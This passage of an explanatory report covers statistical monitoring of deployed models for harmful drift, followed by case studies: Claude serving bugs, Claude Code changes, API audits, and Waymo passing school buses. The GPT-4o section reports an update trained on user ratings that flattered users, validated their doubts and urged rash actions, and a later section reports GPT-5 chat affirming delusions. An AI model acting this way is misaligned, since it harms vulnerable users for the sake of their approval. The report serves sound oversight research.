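$$P(R_T \ge L_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta_T$$

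An ordinary 95% bound has a 95% chance of being right at each look taken separately. Because "for all" is inside the probability, a 95% confidence sequence has that chance of being right at every look at once, so the staff can check it after every case and stop whenever they like without adding false alarms. The split-budget bounds in the example also meet the requirement, but they are looser than necessary.

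One way to build a tighter sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the live risk is at most $m$. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake $\lambda$ before each case. A loss of $Z$ on that case multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$1 + \lambda(Z - m)$$

If the claim is true, the bets do not favour the gambler, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The lower bound at any moment is the smallest $m$ for which the wealth from betting against it has not yet reached 20.

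In the example above, the test tries to refute the claim that the risk is at most 0.15. With a stake of 1, each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.85. After 96 cases, 24 of them wrong, the wealth is $1.85^{24} \times 0.85^{72}$, or about 21, so the alarm sounds after roughly 96 cases instead of 300. This example makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice, because a stake of 1 happens to be close to the best choice for a loss of 0.25, and a real monitor has to estimate the stake from incoming data.

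The betting bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas use also assumes that the average live loss stays constant. For gradual drift, they use a different confidence sequence that tracks the running risk (the average risk over all live cases to date) and remains valid no matter how the data change.

### Changes that come late

A long record of good performance delays an alarm based on the running risk, which is a drawback for detecting gradual harm. Suppose the risk is 0.10 for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 0.25. The running risk takes another 500 cases to pass 0.15, even before any allowance for sampling error. If the jump comes after 10,000 cases, it takes another 5,000.

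Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, address a closely related problem. They show that a detector based on one ordinary confidence sequence becomes slower the later the change arrives. They therefore compute a second sequence at every step, starting from the newest case and working backwards. The detector signals a change when the ranges from the two sequences don't overlap. For a given size of change, the bound on the average delay no longer grows with the length of the period before the change.

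Shekhar and Ramdas's method gives a weaker guarantee on false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas cap the probability of ever raising one, while Shekhar and Ramdas guarantee only that, if nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/(2\alpha) - 3/2$ observations, where $\alpha$ is the error level of each sequence. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, that is about 500 observations. A service that labels 100 cases a day might then have a false alarm every five days, so a busy service needs a much smaller $\alpha$. Shekhar and Ramdas's method still seems the better choice for a monitor that has to run for years.

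Smaller changes also take longer to detect. In simulations by Shekhar and Ramdas, the delay grew roughly with the inverse square of the change, so a rise in risk half as large takes about four times as many cases to detect. They found the same pattern when they applied the method to a classifier whose loss increased.

### Harmless and harmful shifts in experiments

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on artificially damaged images. They trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits, fed it damaged ones in batches of 50 and tested for a 10% increase in errors. Only one type of damage, moving the digit within the image, was consistently harmful, though to a person it is arguably the mildest type they tried. They also added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored a model that outputs a list of candidate labels. They allowed the share of lists missing the correct label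 to rise by five percentage points, and only the heaviest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

They compared the approach with conformal test martingales, which measure evidence that the data have changed. In one simulation, the share of cases in one class rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which barely harmed the classifier's performance. In another, it rose from 50% to 85%, which harmed performance a lot. The martingales behaved similarly in both, even though their scores used the correct answers. Their evidence of a shift can also fade as the changed data become normal.

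*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how, after a change, new cases enter the pool that the monitor uses to rank later cases, which makes those later cases look typical. Kuang and Xia (2026) avoid this in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* by keeping the reference sample fixed. They also prove that a fixed reference sample of a given size limits the power of every detector that makes no assumption about the distribution.

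Tests that detect any kind of shift are still useful because many of them don't need correct answers. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes monitors that learn from incoming text which kind of change to look for. On three datasets, one of them from an AI scribe in clinical use, they detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same false alarm level. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 test streams that contained a shift. For 106 of them, it also raised a false alarm, either before the shift began or on a matching stream without a shift. These figures measure how well the monitor detects shifts, but a shift doesn't necessarily make the classifier miss more dangerous text.

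### Estimating errors without correct answers

A test based on loss needs correct answers, and many services rarely get them. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace them with a second model that estimates, from the input alone, how large the first model's error will be. The estimates can be poor as long as they tend to rank large errors above small ones. The method has three steps:

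1. Train the error estimator on labelled data.
2. On other labelled data, choose a cut-off for a large true error and a cut-off for the estimate, so that the estimator flags as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of mistaken flags below a limit, such as 20%.
3. In use, track the share of cases that the estimator flags, and raise an alarm if it rises too far.

Suppose the estimator correctly flags large errors in 8% of the reference cases and flags another 2% by mistake. Later it flags 18% of live cases. If at most 2% of live cases are still flagged by mistake, at least 16% have large errors, twice the 8% flagged in the reference cases. The real test adds margins for sampling error and uses a confidence sequence for the live data.

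The test assumes that mistaken flags do not become more common. If the extra 8 points come from older patients' long messages, which look difficult but which the model sorts correctly, the alarm is false. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, this assumption held only about half the time, although the violations were often smaller than one percentage point. A hospital can't check the assumption on live data because it lacks the correct answers.

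The estimator also works from the inputs alone, so the method will miss any harm from strict concept drift.

The main experiment used four tabular datasets, including house prices and health records. The researchers removed most of one group from the training data so that the model would do badly on it, then fed that group back in during use. This setup suits the method because the errors are tied to recognisable inputs. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which put the estimated errors straight into the test for average loss, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

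The comparison is not clear-cut because the researchers appear to have scored each method against a version of itself that used the true errors, and those versions disagreed about which shifts were harmful. Of 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful by the test for large errors and only 1,218 by the test for average loss. When fewer shifts count as harmful, a larger share of a method's alarms will tend to be false.

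Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on US census data from 2014 and tested them on other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1% of the harmful shifts. The detection rates may be low partly because the researchers set the tolerance at zero, so even tiny increases in error counted as harmful.

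They also compared the method with Detectron, which looks for harmful shifts by training a new model to give different predictions from the old one on live data. With 2,000 live cases, Detectron detected 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. The error estimator detected 40%, with 2% of its alarms false. Because the estimator missed most harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

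### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, take a middle course. People label a few live cases, another model labels many more, and the human labels correct the bias in the synthetic ones. The estimate of the risk is

$$\hat{R} = \eta\,\tilde{\ell}_{\text{many}} + \left(\ell_{\text{few}} - \eta\,\tilde{\ell}_{\text{few}}\right)$$

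Here $\tilde{\ell}_{\text{many}}$ is the average loss on the large batch according to the synthetic labels. On the small batch, the average loss is $\ell_{\text{few}}$ according to the human labels and $\tilde{\ell}_{\text{few}}$ according to the synthetic labels. The number $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels, and $\eta = 0$ gives the ordinary estimate from human labels.

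Suppose the labelling model finds errors in 12% of the large batch and 11% of the small one, while people find errors in 16% of the small batch. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate is 12% + (16% − 11%), or 17%. The added 5 points correct for errors the labelling model misses. The estimate is right on average however bad the labelling model is, so the cap on false alarms holds without any assumption about the model's quality.

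A bad labelling model makes the test slower. Suppose people and the labelling model each find errors in 20% of cases, and each step has one human label and 15 synthetic ones. With $\eta = 1$, a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of losses cuts the variance of the estimate by about half, while a correlation of 0.5 increases it by 7%. Using synthetic labels also widens the estimate's possible range to between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose $\eta$ from recent data, so that the monitor relies less on a labelling model that adds little.

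The gains in their experiments were modest. Each step included one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, and the researchers set the total error budget at 25%, much looser than the 5% in the example above.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
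| Question answering by a language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

In the second task, using about 7,500 synthetic labels saved the service about 30 human labels. Alarms came earlier with a better labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest model. In the image task, a monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm during the period studied.

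Prediction-powered monitoring still needs true labels from a random sample at every step. If a clinic labels only the cases that patients complain about, the correction will reflect only those cases and the guarantee will no longer hold. For most services, a small random sample with careful human labels seems a better choice than an error estimator whose main assumption nobody can check.

### Severity weights and rare harm

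The loss can give some errors more weight than others. Podkopaev and Ramdas include a version in which the weight depends on the correct answer, so that sending an urgent message to the routine queue can count more than the reverse. Where staff can establish what happened to the patient, they can use the severity of the harm as the loss instead. The average loss is then the severity-weighted rate, and the test raises an alarm when that rate has risen by more than the tolerance. The test does not determine what the weights should be.

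The test does require a maximum weight $L$, because without one a single case could move the average by any amount. This limit is expensive. Hoeffding's margin becomes

$$L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

so raising the maximum weight from 1 to 25 means that the same margin takes 625 times as many labels. In the clinics example, the weighted rate rose from 10 to 28 points per 10,000 messages. Even with one look, no tolerance and a known January rate, Hoeffding's margin would not shrink to the size of that rise until the staff had labelled about 290 million messages. At June's volume that would take more than 900 years.

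Bounds that use the variance of the losses need far fewer messages, because nearly every message causes no harm and has a loss of zero, which keeps the variance small. Bernstein's inequality, one such bound, would need fewer than 100,000 messages if the variance were known. But one patient in hospital accounts for about four-fifths of June's variance, so this figure depends largely on a single case.

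No choice of bound can remove the underlying difficulty, which is that severe harm is rare. Suppose a serious harm occurs in 1 case in 10,000, and the staff want to detect a doubling to 2 in 10,000. Write $p_0$ for the old rate and $p_1$ for the new one. For a single one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the usual approximation gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} \approx 80{,}000$$

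In 80,000 cases, the staff would expect 8 serious harms at the old rate and 16 at the new one. Labelling that many at 100 random cases a week would take about 15 years. This calculation assumes the staff already know the old rate. If they have to estimate it from a sample, they need about 185,000 labelled cases from each period, and more if they test the data repeatedly.

Common harms are much easier to monitor. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100 takes about 800 labelled cases, so a service could track minor harms or near misses and treat a rise in them as a warning of serious harm. This works only if minor and serious harms rise together, which the staff would have to establish separately. For a rare and severe harm, such as the clinics' head injuries, reading individual case reports may be quicker.

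## Claude and GPT-4o: chat assistants that got worse in service

In the sepsis case, the model stayed the same while the patients changed. A chat assistant can get worse even when its users ask the same things as before, because the company keeps changing the model, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, or the servers. This is called behaviour drift. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published accounts of two such episodes, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published accounts of a third. Outsiders can't check the causes or the traffic figures, because only the companies have the logs. But the accounts are detailed, and both companies admit that their tests missed problems that users later noticed.

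### Three server bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in how the company ran its models, which include Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

| Fault | Models | Start | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | Corrected routing from 4 September |
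| Servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Not published | Rollback on 2 September |
| Software dropped likely words | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Not published | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers misdirected many more requests. The second fault was a configuration error that gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that rarely fit the context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

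The third bug affected how the software chose tokens. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one of the likelier ones at random. To find the likeliest tokens quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that returned completely wrong results for certain configurations. A workaround from December 2024 hid this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

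The first signal was user complaints, which began in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, and deployed a fix on day 30 of that fault. The corrected routing did not reach every platform until 18 September. The earliest notice in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its public status page, is dated 9 September, after the main fixes.

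Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. To illustrate why with invented figures, suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall thumbs-down rate rises from 2% to 2.06%, and a new group of users or a popular new task could cause an equally small rise. If 16% are misrouted, the rate reaches 3.3%, which is much harder to overlook.

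Benchmarks have the same weakness. If engineers had sent 1,000 test questions through the faulty routing in early August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. For a model that normally answers 80% correctly, failing all eight would lower the score by 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the score's standard error of about 1.3 points. Anthropic blames its reliance on noisy evaluations and adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted word early in an answer does not necessarily spoil the result. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which suggests that its earlier tests seldom passed through the faulty routing.

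The share of requests also understates how many people the fault affected. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", meaning once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably went there too. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

By the end of August, the three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so engineers looking for a single cause found contradictory reports. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change. The third fault was especially hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work once and then fail, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the work.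 They limit when engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the faulty answers.

Anthropic reported how many requests were misrouted, but did not estimate how much worse the answers were or whether anyone acted on a wrong one. Its figures therefore cannot be weighted by severity.

### Three product changes in Claude Code, spring 2026

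Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the second episode to three changes in the products built around Claude, chiefly Claude Code. The changes did not affect the model, its servers or the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model.

The first change was deliberate. Claude Code lets users set how long the model reasons before it answers, and at the "high" setting it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default to "medium" and told users about the change inside the product. Its internal tests before the change had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the loss acceptable. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April, after 34 days.

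The second was a bug in a change Anthropic made on 26 March to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's idleness. The change was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, but it deleted it at every later turn, so Claude went on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the bug went live.

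The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic's evaluations had shown no decline during several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company does not say how many evaluations the broader set contained. If there were many, one drop of 3% could be chance, though finding it in two models makes that less likely.

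Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected in this episode. Users again reported the problems first, and the company began investigating in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Resolving all three problems took 47 days from the first change. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations to catch faulty servers, but these faults were in the product around the model. It now plans to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of tests on every change to the instructions, and release risky changes gradually.

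### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users, April 2025

OpenAI's episode was much shorter. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

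OpenAI doesn't say what share of traffic the update affected, but the update replaced the existing GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI reports in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* has 500 million users a week. A change that reaches everyone within two days produces a much clearer jump in feedback than one that affects 0.8% of requests. This probably helps explain why the problem with GPT-4o was detected quickly.

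The problem came from training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

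The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the new version based on the evaluation and trial results, and later called this "the wrong call".

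Approval scores can rise while harm grows, because people often like answers that harm them. Suppose that in 500 of every 10,000 conversations, the user is about to do something rash, such as stopping a medicine or sending an angry letter to an employer. The old model usually objects, while the new one usually agrees.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in 9,500 ordinary conversations | 70% | 72% |
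| Approval in 500 risky conversations | 40% | 80% |
| Approval overall | 68.5% | 72.4% |
| Rash plans endorsed | 50 | 300 |

In this invented example, approval rises by about four points while the number of endorsed plans rises sixfold, and half the gain in approval comes from the risky conversations. The problem does not depend on these numbers, because a rating records how a user feels on reading the answer, before the consequences appear. OpenAI says it put too much weight on short-term feedback.

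The trial with users was also a weak check on the training. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but not that the model was better for its users. OpenAI also couldn't rely on the users at risk to complain, since a person who has just heard that a rash plan is brilliant has little reason to press thumbs-down. OpenAI now says that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the user trials look good, and it is adding sycophancy tests to its release checks.

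### Asking the same questions again

Outsiders don't have the logs or the complaints, but they can send an assistant the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this approach widely known. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on tasks such as mathematics, medical exam questions and writing code.

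The result that drew the most attention was on identifying prime numbers. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling 500 primes from 500 composite numbers fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version usually gave only an answer, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

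Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this confuses capability with behaviour. A model acquires its abilities in an expensive first stage of training that companies don't repeat. Fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage, changes how readily the model displays those abilities in response to a given prompt. They also found that the original test was flawed because it used only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. In their interpretation, both versions were guessing, and only the default guess had changed.

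The revised paper added composites and still found a large drop, which seems to contradict this. The choice of numbers probably explains the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. About 19 in 20 of these have a prime factor below 30, which makes them easy to recognise, and Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately excluded such numbers. The March version could apparently recognise easy composites but not hard ones. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so it did worse on this prompt, though a different prompt might have shown the same ability as before.

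The distinction between a change in behaviour and a loss of ability is little comfort to a person who relies on the system. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that either can break a working product. OpenAI also accepted that updates could have such effects. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes OpenAI employees as writing in July 2023 that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", although most metrics had improved.

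### Comparing distributions of answers

A fixed set of questions detects changes only in what the questions cover, and even an unchanged chat model can give different answers to the same question. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two distributions of answers. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the service under test, or from one service at two dates, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source.

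Their preferred test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the same measure of distance that Kore and colleagues applied to chest X-rays. Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which two answers contain the same token. Apart from a scaling factor, the distance is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_1,y_1')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_2,y_2')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_1,y_2)]$$

where $y_1$ and $y_1'$ are answers from the first source and $y_2$ and $y_2'$ are answers from the second. Suppose that two answers from the old model match in 20 positions on average, two from the new model in 22, and one from each in only 15. The distance is then 20 + 22 − 30, or 12. If nothing has changed, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero, apart from sampling error. Shuffling the answers between the two groups, as in the X-ray study, shows whether 12 is more than chance.

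With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical modification about three times in four. The modifications included quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical trace in the text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

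Other tests differ mainly in what they compare. *You've Changed* (2025) applies a standard two-sample test to linguistic features of the text. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test for auditors who have their own copy of the model. They check how highly that copy ranks the words the service produced. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be uniformly distributed.

### What audits of model APIs found in 2025 and 2026

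At a dollar per audit, hourly checks on hundreds of services are expensive. Two studies led by Timothée Chauvin cut the cost by using only the first token of each answer.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the fact that some services return the logarithms of the probabilities behind each token. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and recorded these log probabilities. The values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, so they averaged them over repeated requests. With $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ as the averages for token $i$ in two periods, and $n$ tokens in all, the test statistic is

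$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement by searching for prompts on which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two tokens' raw scores and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, the favourite wins with probability

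$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each have a 50% probability. If a tiny change in the model opens a gap of 0.05 between their logits, the likelier token's probability rises to 99.3%, so a handful of requests can be enough to detect the change. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 2, the same change would have no visible effect.

Both studies measured detection power on deliberately altered open models, some changed by only a single step of fine-tuning. The AUC measures how well a test ranks altered models above unaltered ones.

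| Study | Test | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 2025 | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| 2025 | Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| 2026 | Near-tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 2026 | Model equality testing at zero temperature | 0.88 | $67 |

The two studies used different sets of models, so the figures can be compared only within each study. Model equality testing looks weaker here than in Gao and colleagues' own simulations largely because many of these alterations were much smaller. The near-tied prompts still reached an AUC of 0.87 for one step of fine-tuning.

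In the 2025 study, the researchers then checked 189 live endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Thirty-four of these suspected changes involved models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. In the 2026 study, 8 of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days. A provider's public changelog confirmed one case, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

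These counts are probably low. The 2025 study had no confirmed cases to calibrate against, so it reported a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which small changes would not do. The 2026 study's broader survey also left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excludes many of the most capable models.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) combined evidence from repeated comparisons, as a sequential alarm does, and found that stability differed substantially both between providers of the same model and within a single provider. An endpoint can meet every target for uptime and speed while its answers change. This also matters for regulation, because the model in a company's compliance documents may not be the one it serves (*Silent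 Updates*, 2026).

### Whether an audit would have caught these episodes

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite the Claude bugs of 2025 as a reason for outside monitoring, but a test like theirs would have had difficulty detecting the routing fault. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests goes to faulty servers, an auditor sampling the service sees a mixture of normal and faulty answers. The maximum mean discrepancy is a squared distance, so it is multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$. At 0.8% of requests, it is 1/15,625 of its value when every request is faulty, and even at 16% it is about 1/39. The 2026 study flagged a live change only when at least half of the probability had moved to different tokens, whereas a fault in 16% of requests can move at most 16% of it.

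The changes to Claude Code did not affect the API, so no audit of the API could have found them. A test of ChatGPT might well have detected the GPT-4o update, but only as a change, and it would have flagged a repair that made the model less sycophantic in the same way. Finding out whether an assistant has become more harmful requires grading its responses.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how chat models respond when a user drifts towards delusion or conspiracy theories. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening prompts. Graders marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. In August 2025, the API version of the GPT-5 chat model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as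 helpful behaviour. In October, the model offered under the same name showed the reverse ratio.

The August results came from an earlier project, so a difference in procedure could explain the reversal. That is less likely because GPT-4o went through the same two rounds and behaved about the same in both. The name "gpt-5-chat-latest" also indicates that the model behind it may change. The sample was small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on the combined scores. The reversal relies on grades from another GPT-5 model, though the researchers found that their main results did not depend on the choice of grader.

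They also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, which is what most people use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat more on the website. An API test could therefore overstate or understate harmful behaviour on the website. GPT-4o still showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5 on the website more than five months after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update. Restoring an earlier version may not remove a fault, because that version may already have had a milder form of it.

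### How small a change in conduct a test can detect

Most studies that grade an assistant's conduct report a rate without estimating how much it would vary if the model hadn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers in each round, that is a rise from 4 misaligned answers to 9, and two rounds with an unchanged model would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

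Kaplan's remedy is to check the test the way laboratories check their scales. He first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. He then fine-tunes the model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and raises the harmful share in steps to see how large a shift must be for the test to detect it. When the test finds nothing, he reports how large a change it could have missed. With two sets of 180 questions and one of 35, he could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points in two small open models. A single score across all the questions would have missed the drift, because the drift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests.

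One of the two models could reason before it answered. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, so the drift was already present at lower shares and reasoning had kept it out of the answers.

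Kaplan created this drift on purpose in small models, so the result may not carry over to large commercial ones. It still gives companies a reason to run safety tests with reasoning both on and off, and to repeat them when a default changes. Most Claude Code users kept the medium setting that Anthropic introduced in March 2026, so a safety test at the high setting would not have shown how the model behaved for them.

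## Waymo and stopped school buses: the same failure repeated

People can sometimes find a recurring failure in a dozen cases, while statistical monitors often need hundreds or thousands, but somebody has to collect the reports and notice what they have in common. An unusually well-documented example involves Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet. All 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged sign on the side of the bus) extended, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses, and continued to after the company said it had fixed the problem.

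### From one video to a recall

The first case to attract wide attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street and paused. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of the event from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA had only one report, but it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, based on its discussions with Waymo and the roughly two million miles the company's cars were covering each week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

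School buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. Bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, and the school district reviewed its footage only after the Atlanta case, as its assistant police chief explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The footage showed violations going back to August.

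Waymo's engineers also found a cause in October while analysing a rise in these events, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software tries not to block priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

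On 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) that software updates were in place. On 20 November, the district replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating for about four hours each morning and four each afternoon. Waymo refused, saying its fix had already made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which was a formality because Waymo owned all the cars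 and had already updated them.

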